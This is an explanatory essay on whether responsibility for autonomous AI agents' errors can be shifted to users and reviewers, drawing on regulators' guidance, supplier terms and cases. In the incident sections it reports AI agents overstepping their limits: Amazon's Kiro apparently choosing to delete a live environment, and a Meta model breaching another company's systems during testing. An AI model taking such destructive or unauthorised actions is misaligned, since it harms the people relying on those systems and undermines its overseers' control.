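# Shifting responsibility for autonomous AI agents onto users and human supervisors, and why it fails as a compliance strategy

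## Agents, and the people who may have to answer for them

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, with some freedom to choose how. Companies and public bodies have begun to give agents work that clerks and assistants used to do, such as booking travel or handling claims. An organisation that runs an agent has to decide who answers for its mistakes. One option is to name a person, either the user who gave the agent its task or an employee who reviews what it does. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision among the threats to personal data. Whether the agency is right depends on what people can check, what the law lets an organisation hand over, and what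 is meant by "responsibility".

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Most chatbots respond to a prompt and stop, while an agent goes on to act for someone. William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this difference to the general public in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). In his example, a user is planning an event, and the agent goes into her contacts to send the invitations. Even this simple task involves the data of people who never chose to deal with the agent.

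An AI agent works in a loop. A language model splits the goal into subtasks, picks a tool for each one (a web search, a database query, an email program, a payment service), and uses the result to choose the next step. The AEPD regards this splitting of tasks as what distinguishes agents, since many other systems also use a language model to produce text. In its example, an agent finds a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks the exchange rate, transport routes, weather and news, makes a selection, buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. The employee may have given no instruction other than the calendar entry.

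In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to agents. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of an agent that the regulator adopted for the call: a system based on a language model, with access to tools, memory and an environment, and some autonomy in using them to complete a task. The definition allows for the system to set its own intermediate objectives on the way to a larger one. This matters for responsibility because somebody chose the overall goal, but perhaps nobody chose the intermediate ones, and a single instruction can set off dozens of actions that no person decided on individually.

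The AEPD points out that every call to an outside service is in effect a partial output of the agent, which may contain personal data and which neither the user nor the organisation necessarily sees. Agents get into other systems by using the user's login or the organisation's account, or by controlling the cursor on the user's screen. An agent with that access could, by mistake or because of an attack, consent to something or enter a contract in the user's name. The other system's records will then often show that the user did it.

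Errors also build up over a task. Suppose, for illustration, that each step independently goes right 99% of the time. A twenty-step task then goes entirely right about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can make things worse. In the case that the AEPD describes, a badly written database query returns incomplete data, the agent treats the data as complete, and every later step builds on the mistake. A small difference in timing or wording can also lead the agent to take different steps on the next run, so one good result is only weak evidence that the next will be good.

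### An insurer's claims agent

The following sections use an invented example. An insurer has an agent that reads claims files, decides claims, writes to claimants and updates the insurer's records. A claims manager sets it to work on each day's queue. It handles 3,000 cases a day, and five employees approve its work, 600 cases each. One day, with a reviewer's approval, the agent sends a claimant's medical file to a stranger and refuses another claim that the policy covers.

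If each case takes ten tool calls, the manager's one instruction in the morning has produced 30,000 actions by the evening. The reviewers have approved 3,000 cases but not the individual actions, and they may not know what most of those actions were.

The misdirected file is a plausible error. In *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), the law firm TLT lists among the regulator's concerns that an agent might disclose health records or other especially sensitive information, known in law as special category data, to an unauthorised third party.

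### How much freedom an agent has, and who sets it

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much is left to the people in charge. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, the AEPD uses four levels. It cites as background *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which has five levels, each named after the user's role. The AEPD's levels and these five correspond roughly as follows.

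| Level in the AEPD guidance | User's role in Feng and colleagues | What it would mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes, a human acts | Operator | The agent suggests a decision and drafts a letter; an employee decides the claim and sends the letter |
| The agent and a human collaborate | Collaborator | The two divide each file between them, and the employee can take over any part |
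| The agent acts, a human advises or approves | Consultant or approver | The agent decides and drafts; the letter goes out once a reviewer approves it |
| The agent acts, a human observes | Observer | The agent decides and sends; employees can read a log and switch the agent off |

The insurer's agent sits on the third level, which covers two very different roles for the human. Feng and colleagues call these roles consultant and approver. A consultant sees the agent's plan before the work starts, asks for changes, and comments as the work goes on. An approver sees the plan only for information and comes in when the agent is stuck or needs a signature. An organisation that reports "the agent acts and a human approves" could have either arrangement. The insurer's reviewers are approvers because they see a finished decision and can let it through or stop it.

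Feng and colleagues think approval suits work with many low-stakes decisions, where an occasional error does little harm. They place high-stakes work that needs expertise nearer the operator's end, partly because a lack of human involvement there leads to disputes over accountability. By that standard the insurer has put its agent on the wrong level, since refusing a medical claim is not a low-stakes decision. They also ask how a designer can keep approvers from approving things without checking them, but they don't answer the question.

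Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. To show this, they keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and vary the user's role. In each case the request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user runs the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user reads. As an approver, the user confirms the format of the report and perhaps supplies a password. As an observer, the user receives the report and has no control along the way except an emergency switch.

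Feng and colleagues write for the developers who build agents, but the AEPD leaves the choice of autonomy level to the controller, in this case the insurer. It wants the controller to justify the level, base it on evidence and document it for each use of personal data. The ICO takes a similar position. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it expects the degree of autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk.

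The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its report on agents, accepts that nobody fully controls an agent's behaviour once it is running, but notes that organisations still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. When the ICO opened its call for evidence, its director of technology regulation said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Users make some of these choices. The AEPD suggests letting them add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain sum. The insurer's five reviewers had no say in the level, the daily volume or how many reviewers there would be.

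### The parties and their legal roles

Five parties can have a stake when an agent goes wrong. The user gives the agent its task, and may be an employee, like the claims manager, or a member of the public. The reviewer, whom regulators also call a "human supervisor", approves, checks or stops what the agent does. The deploying organisation uses the agent in its own operations. The supplier builds or sells the agent. The data subject is the person whose personal data the agent processes, here the two claimants and everyone else in the files. One person can hold two of these positions, as a shopper does by telling an agent to buy something and then confirming the payment, which makes them both user and reviewer.

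The AEPD says that three groups determine how an agent behaves: the developers, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its objectives and chooses which tools it can use. Reviewers are not among them. They have influence only after the agent has produced something, mostly by rejecting it.

Data protection law has its own roles, which do not match these five one for one. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018. The UK kept a version of it, the UK GDPR, with the same roles. A controller decides why and how personal data is processed (the "purposes and means" of processing). A processor is a separate person or body that processes personal data on the controller's behalf. A person acting under the controller's authority, the term used in Article 29, is someone such as an employee who has access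 to the data and may process it only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

In the example, the insurer is the controller. The claims manager and the five reviewers act under its authority. If the supplier runs the agent as a service and handles the claims files in doing so, it is a processor. It could become a controller itself if it used the files for its own purposes, such as training its models. A clinic that sends treatment records to the insurer is a second controller, since it has its own reasons for holding them. The AEPD uses nearly the same case, with an agent at the clinic.

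The agent holds none of these roles. The AEPD classes it as a means of processing, and the ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, "even if organisations using agentic AI may seek to blame it for errors". For a first analysis, the Spanish agency recommends imagining people doing the same work. The business trip could go to an office assistant, who would be an employee, or to an outside travel agency, which would be a processor. In both cases the organisation that wanted the trip booked would remain the controller. The comparison helps to identify the controller but is less useful for assigning blame, because an assistant can notice an odd instruction and ask about it, and can lose her job for not asking. When an agent replaces the assistant, the people nearest to the mistake are its user and its reviewer.

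### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose that the insurer's staff policy contains the sentence "The reviewer is responsible for the agent's output." It could mean four different things.

Making someone responsible for an agent could mean giving them the task of opening each case, comparing the agent's decision with the file, and stopping any wrong decisions. Regulators want organisations to assign this task. The AEPD recommends human approval before irreversible steps such as payments or permanent deletion. The ICO has suggested, as Legal 500 reports, that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The registered owner has work to do, but the word "owner" does not by itself make that person liable when the work goes badly.

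The sentence could also be about who takes the blame inside the insurer, through a warning, a lost bonus or a dismissal. Management decides that within the limits of employment law, and the claimants have no part in it. Doing a task badly often leads to blame, but it doesn't have to. A reviewer who had the wrong address in front of him and time to read it deserves more blame than one whose screen showed only a name and a button.

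Someone may also be liable to the injured claimants. One wants compensation because a stranger has her medical file. The other wants the money due under his policy, and perhaps compensation for the delay. Both are the insurer's customers, and neither has heard of the reviewer.

Liability to a regulator is separate, because a data protection authority can investigate, order changes and impose fines whether or not any claimant complains. The law sets the terms of liability to both claimants and regulators (for data protection, chiefly in Articles 82 and 83 GDPR), whereas the insurer writes its own task descriptions and runs its own disciplinary process.

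Several parties can therefore be responsible for a single incident. In the case of the misdirected file, the reviewer was supposed to catch the error, but the manager who gave each reviewer 600 cases may deserve most of the blame. The insurer must answer to the claimant and the regulator. A contract may require the supplier to reimburse the insurer, but that does not by itself change whom the claimant can pursue.

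Much of the dispute over users and reviewers comes from confusing these meanings. People who defend the reviewer's sign-off by saying that somebody must be responsible for each decision usually mean the task, because if no one in particular has to look, no one will. People who insist that the organisation remains responsible usually mean the two liabilities. Both can be right about the same insurer. But an insurer that has told the reviewer to check is wrong to conclude that the claimant's complaint is now the reviewer's problem. Nor does the insurer's duty to compensate the claimant show that the reviewer has nothing to answer for to his employer, if he had time to open the letter and approved it unread.

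## How organisations make users and reviewers responsible, and the case for doing so

An organisation can name the user or the reviewer as responsible in advance, through a contract, a notice, a staff rule or an approval step, or after something has gone wrong, in a press statement or a legal defence. A supplier can use little besides its contract and its product design, whereas an employer can use any of these methods on its own staff.

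### Terms of service

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a section on its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots". The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and is responsible for the actions it takes and the content it shares on the user's behalf. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. If the agent buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction and must monitor the account and take any error to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these new duties to 30 September 2026.

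The section therefore gives the user both the task of reviewing the agent's work and liability, at least as between the user and OpenAI. It does not specify how much review is enough. After an expensive mistake, OpenAI could argue that the user reviewed too little, and the user would have no agreed standard to point to.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for all "Actions" that its services take for them, such as operating software, processing data or interacting with other systems. Users also promise that directing Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to take these actions will not break any law. Anthropic also warns that actions may not be error-free "or operate as you intended", so users are responsible even when the agent does something they did not want. The clause on responsibility was still in the terms in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Agentic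 AI Actions and User Responsibility*.

Microsoft (2025) makes users of its consumer assistant Copilot "solely responsible" for the actions they request and for "any results or consequences". An earlier version of Google's business terms for *Gemini Enterprise* (2025) made the customer solely responsible for configuring and supervising the agents, authorising their access to data and systems, and everything the agents do. In its terms for Antigravity, a tool for building and running agents, Google also leaves it to the user to decide whether an agent is fit for a particular use.

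Companies whose websites and systems agents visit have begun to do the same. PromptArmor, a security vendor that collects such clauses, quotes one from the American bank Chase, which holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has rewritten its terms to cover what an AI does on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool the customer connected. It calls this "shared responsibility". The law firm Fenwick suggests in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that developers work with platforms on technology that shows each platform's terms to the human user for acceptance and logs the result. The user could then have a separate contract with each website the agent visits.

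Much of the practical shift in responsibility comes from limits on compensation. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Business customers usually get a higher cap. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* gives the typical one as the preceding twelve months' fees. Anthropic's users also agree to indemnify the company, or cover its losses, for claims that arise from their use of the service or of Claude's actions. A stranger who has not agreed to these terms could still sue Anthropic over something a user's agent did, and Anthropic could then try to recover the cost from the user. Anthropic's limits apply only as far as the law allows, and a later section covers how far that is for private users.

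Suppliers can divide responsibility differently, and sometimes do. OpenAI promises to indemnify its business customers against third-party claims that the output infringes intellectual property, but there are exceptions, such as when the customer ignored the filters or altered the output. The Loyal Agents project, which compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, notes that a company building an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties to its own customers even when the model's supplier accepts none.

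In a business contract, "you" usually means the company. If the insurer bought its claims agent on terms like Google's, the insurer would be solely responsible for supervising the agent, and the claims manager would not be a party to the contract. Google's terms also make a team's administrator responsible for everything the team's users do. Such contracts move responsibility from the supplier to the deploying organisation. The organisation needs other means to pass any of it on to employees.

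### Permission prompts and notices

A permission prompt is an agent's request for its user to approve an action before the agent takes it. It works as a safeguard, since a user who spots a wrong address can stop the email. It also produces evidence, because every approval can leave a log entry with a person's name and the time. After an incident, the organisation can use that entry to show that someone agreed to the step that caused the harm.

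Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has used prompts in this second way. When journalists linked its coding agent Kiro to a service interruption, a spokesperson replied that Kiro "puts developers in control", that users configure what it may do, and that by default it asks for authorisation before taking any action. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports the reply, which does not specify whether the engineer saw a prompt on that occasion or what it showed. Requests to "modify the environment" and to "delete the live environment and rebuild it" could lead to the same action, but approving the first is much weaker evidence of informed consent. People also approve most prompts, as a later section discusses.

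Organisations use notices to ask users to check an AI system's work, but a notice does not stop anything if they fail to. Microsoft tells Copilot users always to use their judgement and to check information before acting on it. OpenAI tells customers of its healthcare product to verify its output and not to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. Anthropic tells users not to rely on any output or action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. A user who followed that literally would do most of the work twice. For an agent's actions, the advice often comes too late, because the agent has already made a payment by the time anyone can confirm that it was correct.

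A notice can also be so broad that even the company that wrote it doesn't take it seriously. Microsoft's terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", though the same terms also cover shopping and automated tasks. When people ridiculed the phrase, Microsoft dismissed it as a leftover from an earlier product, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. A warning that the supplier considers out of date is poor evidence that users knew the risks they were accepting.

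### Staff policies and sign-off rules

An employer can adopt a rule that whoever runs an agent is the author of its work. An employee then cannot blame the agent for a faulty report, just as a manager cannot usually blame a spreadsheet. The Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, has a public rule of this kind. Programmers who submit code add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to contribute it. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents from adding the line. The human submitter has to review the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

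The rule settles who must answer questions about the code, and it suits the kernel well. Contributors choose what to submit and when, have no daily quota, and can leave out generated code they don't understand. After a contributor signs, the kernel's maintainers also review the code themselves and can reject it. An employer that copies the sentence about full responsibility won't get the same effect unless it also lets staff hold work back and provides a second review.

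Sign-off rules require a named person's approval before an agent's work takes effect. The insurer has one, and Amazon had one for its coding agent, Kiro. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it can push changes. In the incident he describes, the agent had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were wider than expected because of a human error. A sign-off rule works only if the agent's access is set up so that it cannot act without the signature.

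### Blaming the user after an incident

The Kiro incident is the clearest example of an organisation blaming the user after the event. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that Kiro had interrupted an AWS service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours the previous December. The employees said the engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

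Amazon published a rebuttal saying the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to Amazon, someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that determines what an account can do), and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and told journalists it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them.

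Amazon may well be right about the access controls. The reports against it also describe permissions that were too broad, and even Gizmodo, which scorns the rebuttal, concedes that a person could have made the same error. But "user error, not AI" treats the two causes as mutually exclusive. If the newspaper's sources are right, the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose to carry it out. Either narrower permissions or an agent that left the environment alone would have prevented the interruption.

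It is also unclear who the "user" was. Amazon did not name the person who configured the role. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which suggests the engineer may not have known how much access the agent had. According to Gizmodo, Amazon had reportedly advised its staff to use Kiro over competing tools that many engineers preferred. Amazon also supplied the agent, deployed it and employed the engineer, so it had an interest in defending its product when it explained the incident.

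After the interruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. No individual engineer could have imposed that rule on everyone else. Amazon calls the rule one of several safeguards and denies that the interruption was serious. But the change is evidence against Amazon's own description of what happened, because a company does not usually change a permission process after one person's slip unless the process played some part in it.

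In 2024 Air Canada tried to hold a customer responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction after the trip. Its answer linked to the airline's page on the subject, which contradicted the chatbot, according to the law firm DWW. When the airline refused the refund, Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

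In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (reproduced in Low, 2024). The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

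Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, which is the "check the output" notice used as a legal defence. The facts strongly favoured this defence, since the right answer was one click away, but the tribunal rejected it. According to the decision, quoted in Sookman (2024), the airline did not explain "why customers should have to double-check information" on one part of its website against another. The tribunal found that Moffatt had acted reasonably and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The total award was $812.02, according to the law firm Lerners.

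The decision has limited weight as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, a chatbot that answers questions is simpler than an agent, and the tribunal did not have to consider a contract clause like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic now use. Its reasoning still applies to some agents, because the customer deals with one company, and that company chose to offer an unreliable source alongside a reliable one under its own name.

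Companies can also blame a business partner. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta attributed this to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent testing company, which it said had inadvertently given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, *6th August 2026*, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that the model, once online, exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches in the preceding weeks.

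Meta, like Amazon, attributes what the model did to a person who set its access wrongly. Meta's explanation is easier to defend because Irregular specialises in this work, controlled the configuration, and could negotiate or refuse the contract. An engineer using a tool her employer recommends has much less expertise, control over the configuration, and freedom to negotiate or refuse.

Blaming the contractor did not satisfy everyone. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that misconfigurations with testing partners are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high", and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The office treated choosing and controlling a contractor as part of the developer's own job, though it did not absolve Irregular and its letter has no legal force. Most people would regard choosing a supervisor for an agent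 in the same way.

### The case for user and reviewer responsibility

These incidents show companies using the idea badly, but they don't prove the idea wrong. There are good reasons to hold the people closest to an agent responsible for at least some of what it does.

AI suppliers argue mainly that users are responsible because they control the agent. OpenAI's clause on agents begins by stating that the user decides how to use them, and it bases the user's responsibility on that. Someone who tells an agent to pay the usual supplier knows which supplier that is, whether the last delivery arrived, and whether a payment of £40,000 would be normal, while the company that built the agent does not. The user can also easily withhold the company credit card or require approval for payments above £500.

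The general version of this argument in law and economics, best known from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If the supplier paid for every mistake, users would have less reason to write careful instructions or keep permissions narrow. Some would give an agent access to everything to save time, and the supplier would pass the cost of their carelessness on to all subscribers.

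The argument assumes that users understand what they are permitting, including what an agent can do by combining two permissions that look harmless separately. It also assumes that they have time to set the limits properly, and that they can narrow the permissions and still get the job done. A freelancer who connects an agent to her own accounts may meet all of these conditions. The Amazon engineer, who had broader permissions than expected, probably did not meet the first. At the insurer, the argument applies in part to the claims manager, who sets the agent to work and has some influence over how it does the job. It hardly applies to the five reviewers, who set neither the goal nor the permissions, though they can easily avoid approving a letter that is visibly wrong.

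Supporters of named reviewers rely more on how responsibility affects behaviour. If five employees share a queue and nobody in particular answers for any case, each can assume that someone else has looked. Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability helps. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people working with an automated aid on a simulated task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

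That supports putting a name next to each approval. But the participants had other information to compare with the aid's advice, and accountability made them more likely to use it. A reviewer who sees only a finished letter and a button has little to compare the letter with, and one with 600 cases a day doesn't have time to open each file, however worried she is about blame. She may also protect herself at the claimants' expense, for example by rejecting anything unusual. The argument assumes that the reviewer was careless and could have done better. If she was already doing all that the working day allowed, accountability moves the blame without improving her reviews.

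A stronger argument compares users with professionals. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and auditors have long answered for work that they sign, whoever prepared it. Courts have applied this principle to AI without much difficulty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and stood by it after the other side could not find the cases. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules required the lawyers to ensure that their filings were accurate, so they could not credibly have blamed OpenAI.

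The result in this case seems fair for several reasons. Lawyers are trained to tell whether a cited case exists and supports the point, and they can check a citation in minutes using a database independent of the chatbot. They can also ask the court for more time or decline to sign, and a professional body will support them if they refuse. Reviewers in most organisations have at most some of these advantages. The insurer's reviewers may be experienced in claims, but they did not choose their caseload, and if they refuse to approve anything they have not read, claims will pile up and they will have to explain the delay to their manager.

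The professional model also leaves the organisation responsible. The judge in *Mata* made the firm jointly liable with the two lawyers for the fine, in line with a federal rule that ordinarily makes a law firm jointly responsible for such violations by its staff. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with invented citations in two cases and warned that lawyers who file false material risk serious sanctions, including contempt proceedings. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough. On this model, an organisation that wants its reviewers to answer for their signatures as lawyers do would share that responsibility.

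Another argument is that a supplier cannot foresee and test every use of an agent it sells to insurers, schools and people planning weddings. Someone who knows the particular job has to decide whether the agent suits it. This is why Google makes its Antigravity customers decide whether an agent is fit for the use, and why OpenAI leaves its business customers to evaluate output for their own case, with human review "as appropriate". Any other rule might push suppliers to forbid whole categories of use, or to sell only to customers they can supervise.

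This is a reasonable argument about suppliers, within limits. The supplier sees failures across thousands of customers, so it knows more than any of them about how the agent tends to go wrong, while each customer knows more about its own work. The argument assumes that customers have both kinds of knowledge, and time to test. Some large companies do, or can demand the information before they buy, but few private users are in either position.

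This argument gives the deploying organisation very little help, however. The insurer did foresee this use, because it chose to have the agent decide medical claims. It also holds the records of how past decisions turned out, and it could have run the agent on old files for a month before letting the agent write to anyone. When the insurer tells its reviewers that they are responsible for the output, it cannot use the supplier's excuse that nobody could have known what the agent would be used for.

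The last argument is that customers consent to the risk. Adults and companies allocate risk by contract all the time, and the allocation affects the price. Anthropic states that its limits on liability are essential to the terms and that it would not offer the service on those terms without them. A customer who wants cover for an agent's mistakes can pay for it elsewhere, buy insurance, or not use an agent. Such terms are ordinary between two companies with lawyers, and forbidding them would mostly raise prices for customers who are content to carry the risk. An insurer that buys a cheap agent with a low liability cap has accepted that risk, and has little ground to complain later that the supplier didn't warn it the software could fail.

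Consent requires knowing what one is agreeing to, time to find out, and an alternative. OpenAI warns users not to enable an app in ChatGPT unless they trust it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy, so someone who connects ten apps has ten more sets of documents to read. The only remedy for Copilot or Claude users who dislike a change in the terms is to stop using the product. That may be enough for someone who uses it at home, but an employee whose manager has made the agent part of the job doesn't have that option, and she usually isn't a party to the contract. She consents to being "responsible for the agent's output" through a staff policy that she has to accept to keep working.

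Neither kind of consent binds the claimants. The woman whose medical file went to a stranger agreed to neither the supplier's terms nor the insurer's staff policy, and her claim does not depend on either.

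## The case for holding the organisation responsible

The AEPD groups these practices under the heading "Shift all responsibility to the user or human supervision". It lists them among the problems that arise when an organisation's own authorised processing goes wrong, alongside weak governance and keeping data too long. It lists attacks by outsiders separately.

The agency accepts that human supervision can be essential, but warns that after a failure people may be tempted to blame the supervisor and ignore the wider problems that made the failure possible. This happens with other technologies too, whenever an organisation uses supervision to make up for faults in the design of the processing, the system or its governance. Users and supervisors should have "a clearly assigned responsibility, but within limits". Neither can replace the controller's diligence in designing the processing and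 choosing the agent.

The insurer's reviewer is there to stop a letter that is visibly going to the wrong person. The insurer has to find out why the agent could send a medical file to an address that appears nowhere in the claimant's records, and more careful review will not explain that.

The AEPD describes diligence mostly as work done before any review. The controller should find out which outside services the agent uses, read their terms, and consider whether another tool would do. Where the effect on people could be serious, it should also run tests and study incidents that other controllers have reported. The agency wants controllers to assume that some failures will happen and to design the processing so that those failures do little harm. An organisation that has done this can hardly present an error as a surprise caused by one employee.

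In January 2026 the ICO refused to treat agents as legal entities that organisations could blame, and wrote that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The word "therefore" implies that human responsibility belongs to the organisation, though an employer might prefer to read it as belonging to the nearest human. The statement is about blaming the agent, and an organisation that can no longer do that may blame the reviewer instead. The Spanish agency's passage covers blaming the reviewer. Both are regulators' guidance, and a later section covers what the law requires.

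### Choice, control and gain

The insurer chose to use an agent, chose this one, and decided that it would rule on medical claims. The GDPR defines a controller by choices of this kind. The AEPD applies the same idea even to a single log entry. When a log shows that an agent opened a file, the agency traces the access to the system's design, its configuration, or a user's prompt, and it notes that the controller contributed to the design at least by choosing the agent. The claims manager's prompt started the day's queue, but other people had already decided nearly everything about how the agent would handle it.

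An organisation is not to blame for every accident with a tool it chose. A company that buys a van is not at fault whenever a driver speeds, because the driver decides how fast to go. The insurer's reviewers don't have that kind of control over the agent, because they only approve finished work. The argument that an organisation is responsible because it chose the agent therefore gets stronger as the agent becomes more autonomous.

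The organisation is also the only party that can change the design. Calabresi's principle, which supported making users responsible, here supports making the insurer responsible instead for many errors. Suppose the agent misaddresses one letter in 1,000, or three a day, and the reviewers catch two of them. Over 250 working days, 250 letters go to strangers. If the insurer threatens to dismiss the reviewers and they start catching 80%, 150 still go out. Only the insurer can add a software rule that holds back any letter whose address differs from the policy record. The rule would stop nearly all of the misaddressed letters and might take a programmer a few days to write. Some errors need a person to catch them, such as a refusal based on a misread doctor's letter, but the insurer decides how long the reviewer has to read that letter.

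Another reason to hold the organisation responsible is that it gains from using the agent. If a claims handler could decide 30 cases a day, the insurer would need 100 handlers to do what the agent and five reviewers do now, and it keeps most of what it saves on the other 95 salaries. If it also pays for the errors, it has to weigh them against those savings, and it may find that ten reviewers are worth having. If the losses fall instead on claimants who never complain and reviewers who lose their jobs, the insurer has no reason to count them and will run the agent faster than it should. By the same reasoning, a freelancer who runs an agent for her own benefit is at least partly responsible for it, since she keeps the time it saves.

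### The moral crumple zone

Blaming individuals can also hide causes that will produce the next failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a complex automated system, a human operator who had only limited control over what the system did can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

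One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water to part of the system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and the water cooling the core drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators, surrounded by alarms, thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

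Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The US president's commission of investigation also wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Yet the commission found systemic problems too, and recommended more attention to how people and control systems work together. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water level and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the blocked pipe but kept the reactor running, and staff had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money.

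Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes. But even a careful new crew would have had the same panel with the same gauge missing. The insurer's reviewer has a similar problem, because the screen shows the finished letter but not the address in the policy file.

She also gives a case where the pattern did not appear. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine was malfunctioning, except when patients reported pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is publicised immediately and they could see that something was wrong. An approval step tends to create both conditions. The log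 names the approver on the first day and shows that he had the letter in front of him, while it may take weeks to find out why the agent chose that address.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. She draws on a handful of well-known accidents, so her work cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere.

### How supervision can excuse a bad system

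Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, studied 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect, which the next section examines, and that the policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency can add a human overseer and get approval for an unreliable tool that it could not otherwise defend.

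Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when deciding sentences, as long as they kept their discretion and the score came with a list of known concerns. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green objects that a score is useless if it can only confirm what the judge has already decided. To improve sentences, a score has to change some of them, so its accuracy matters a great deal, and the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate. He thinks the court should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on the judge.

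Organisations that shift responsibility onto users and supervisors can take credit for a system's successes and pass on its failures. Green reports that Austria's public employment service praises the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but calls it just a "second opinion" when people object. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the police officers who used it. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy" and insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although according to Green he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

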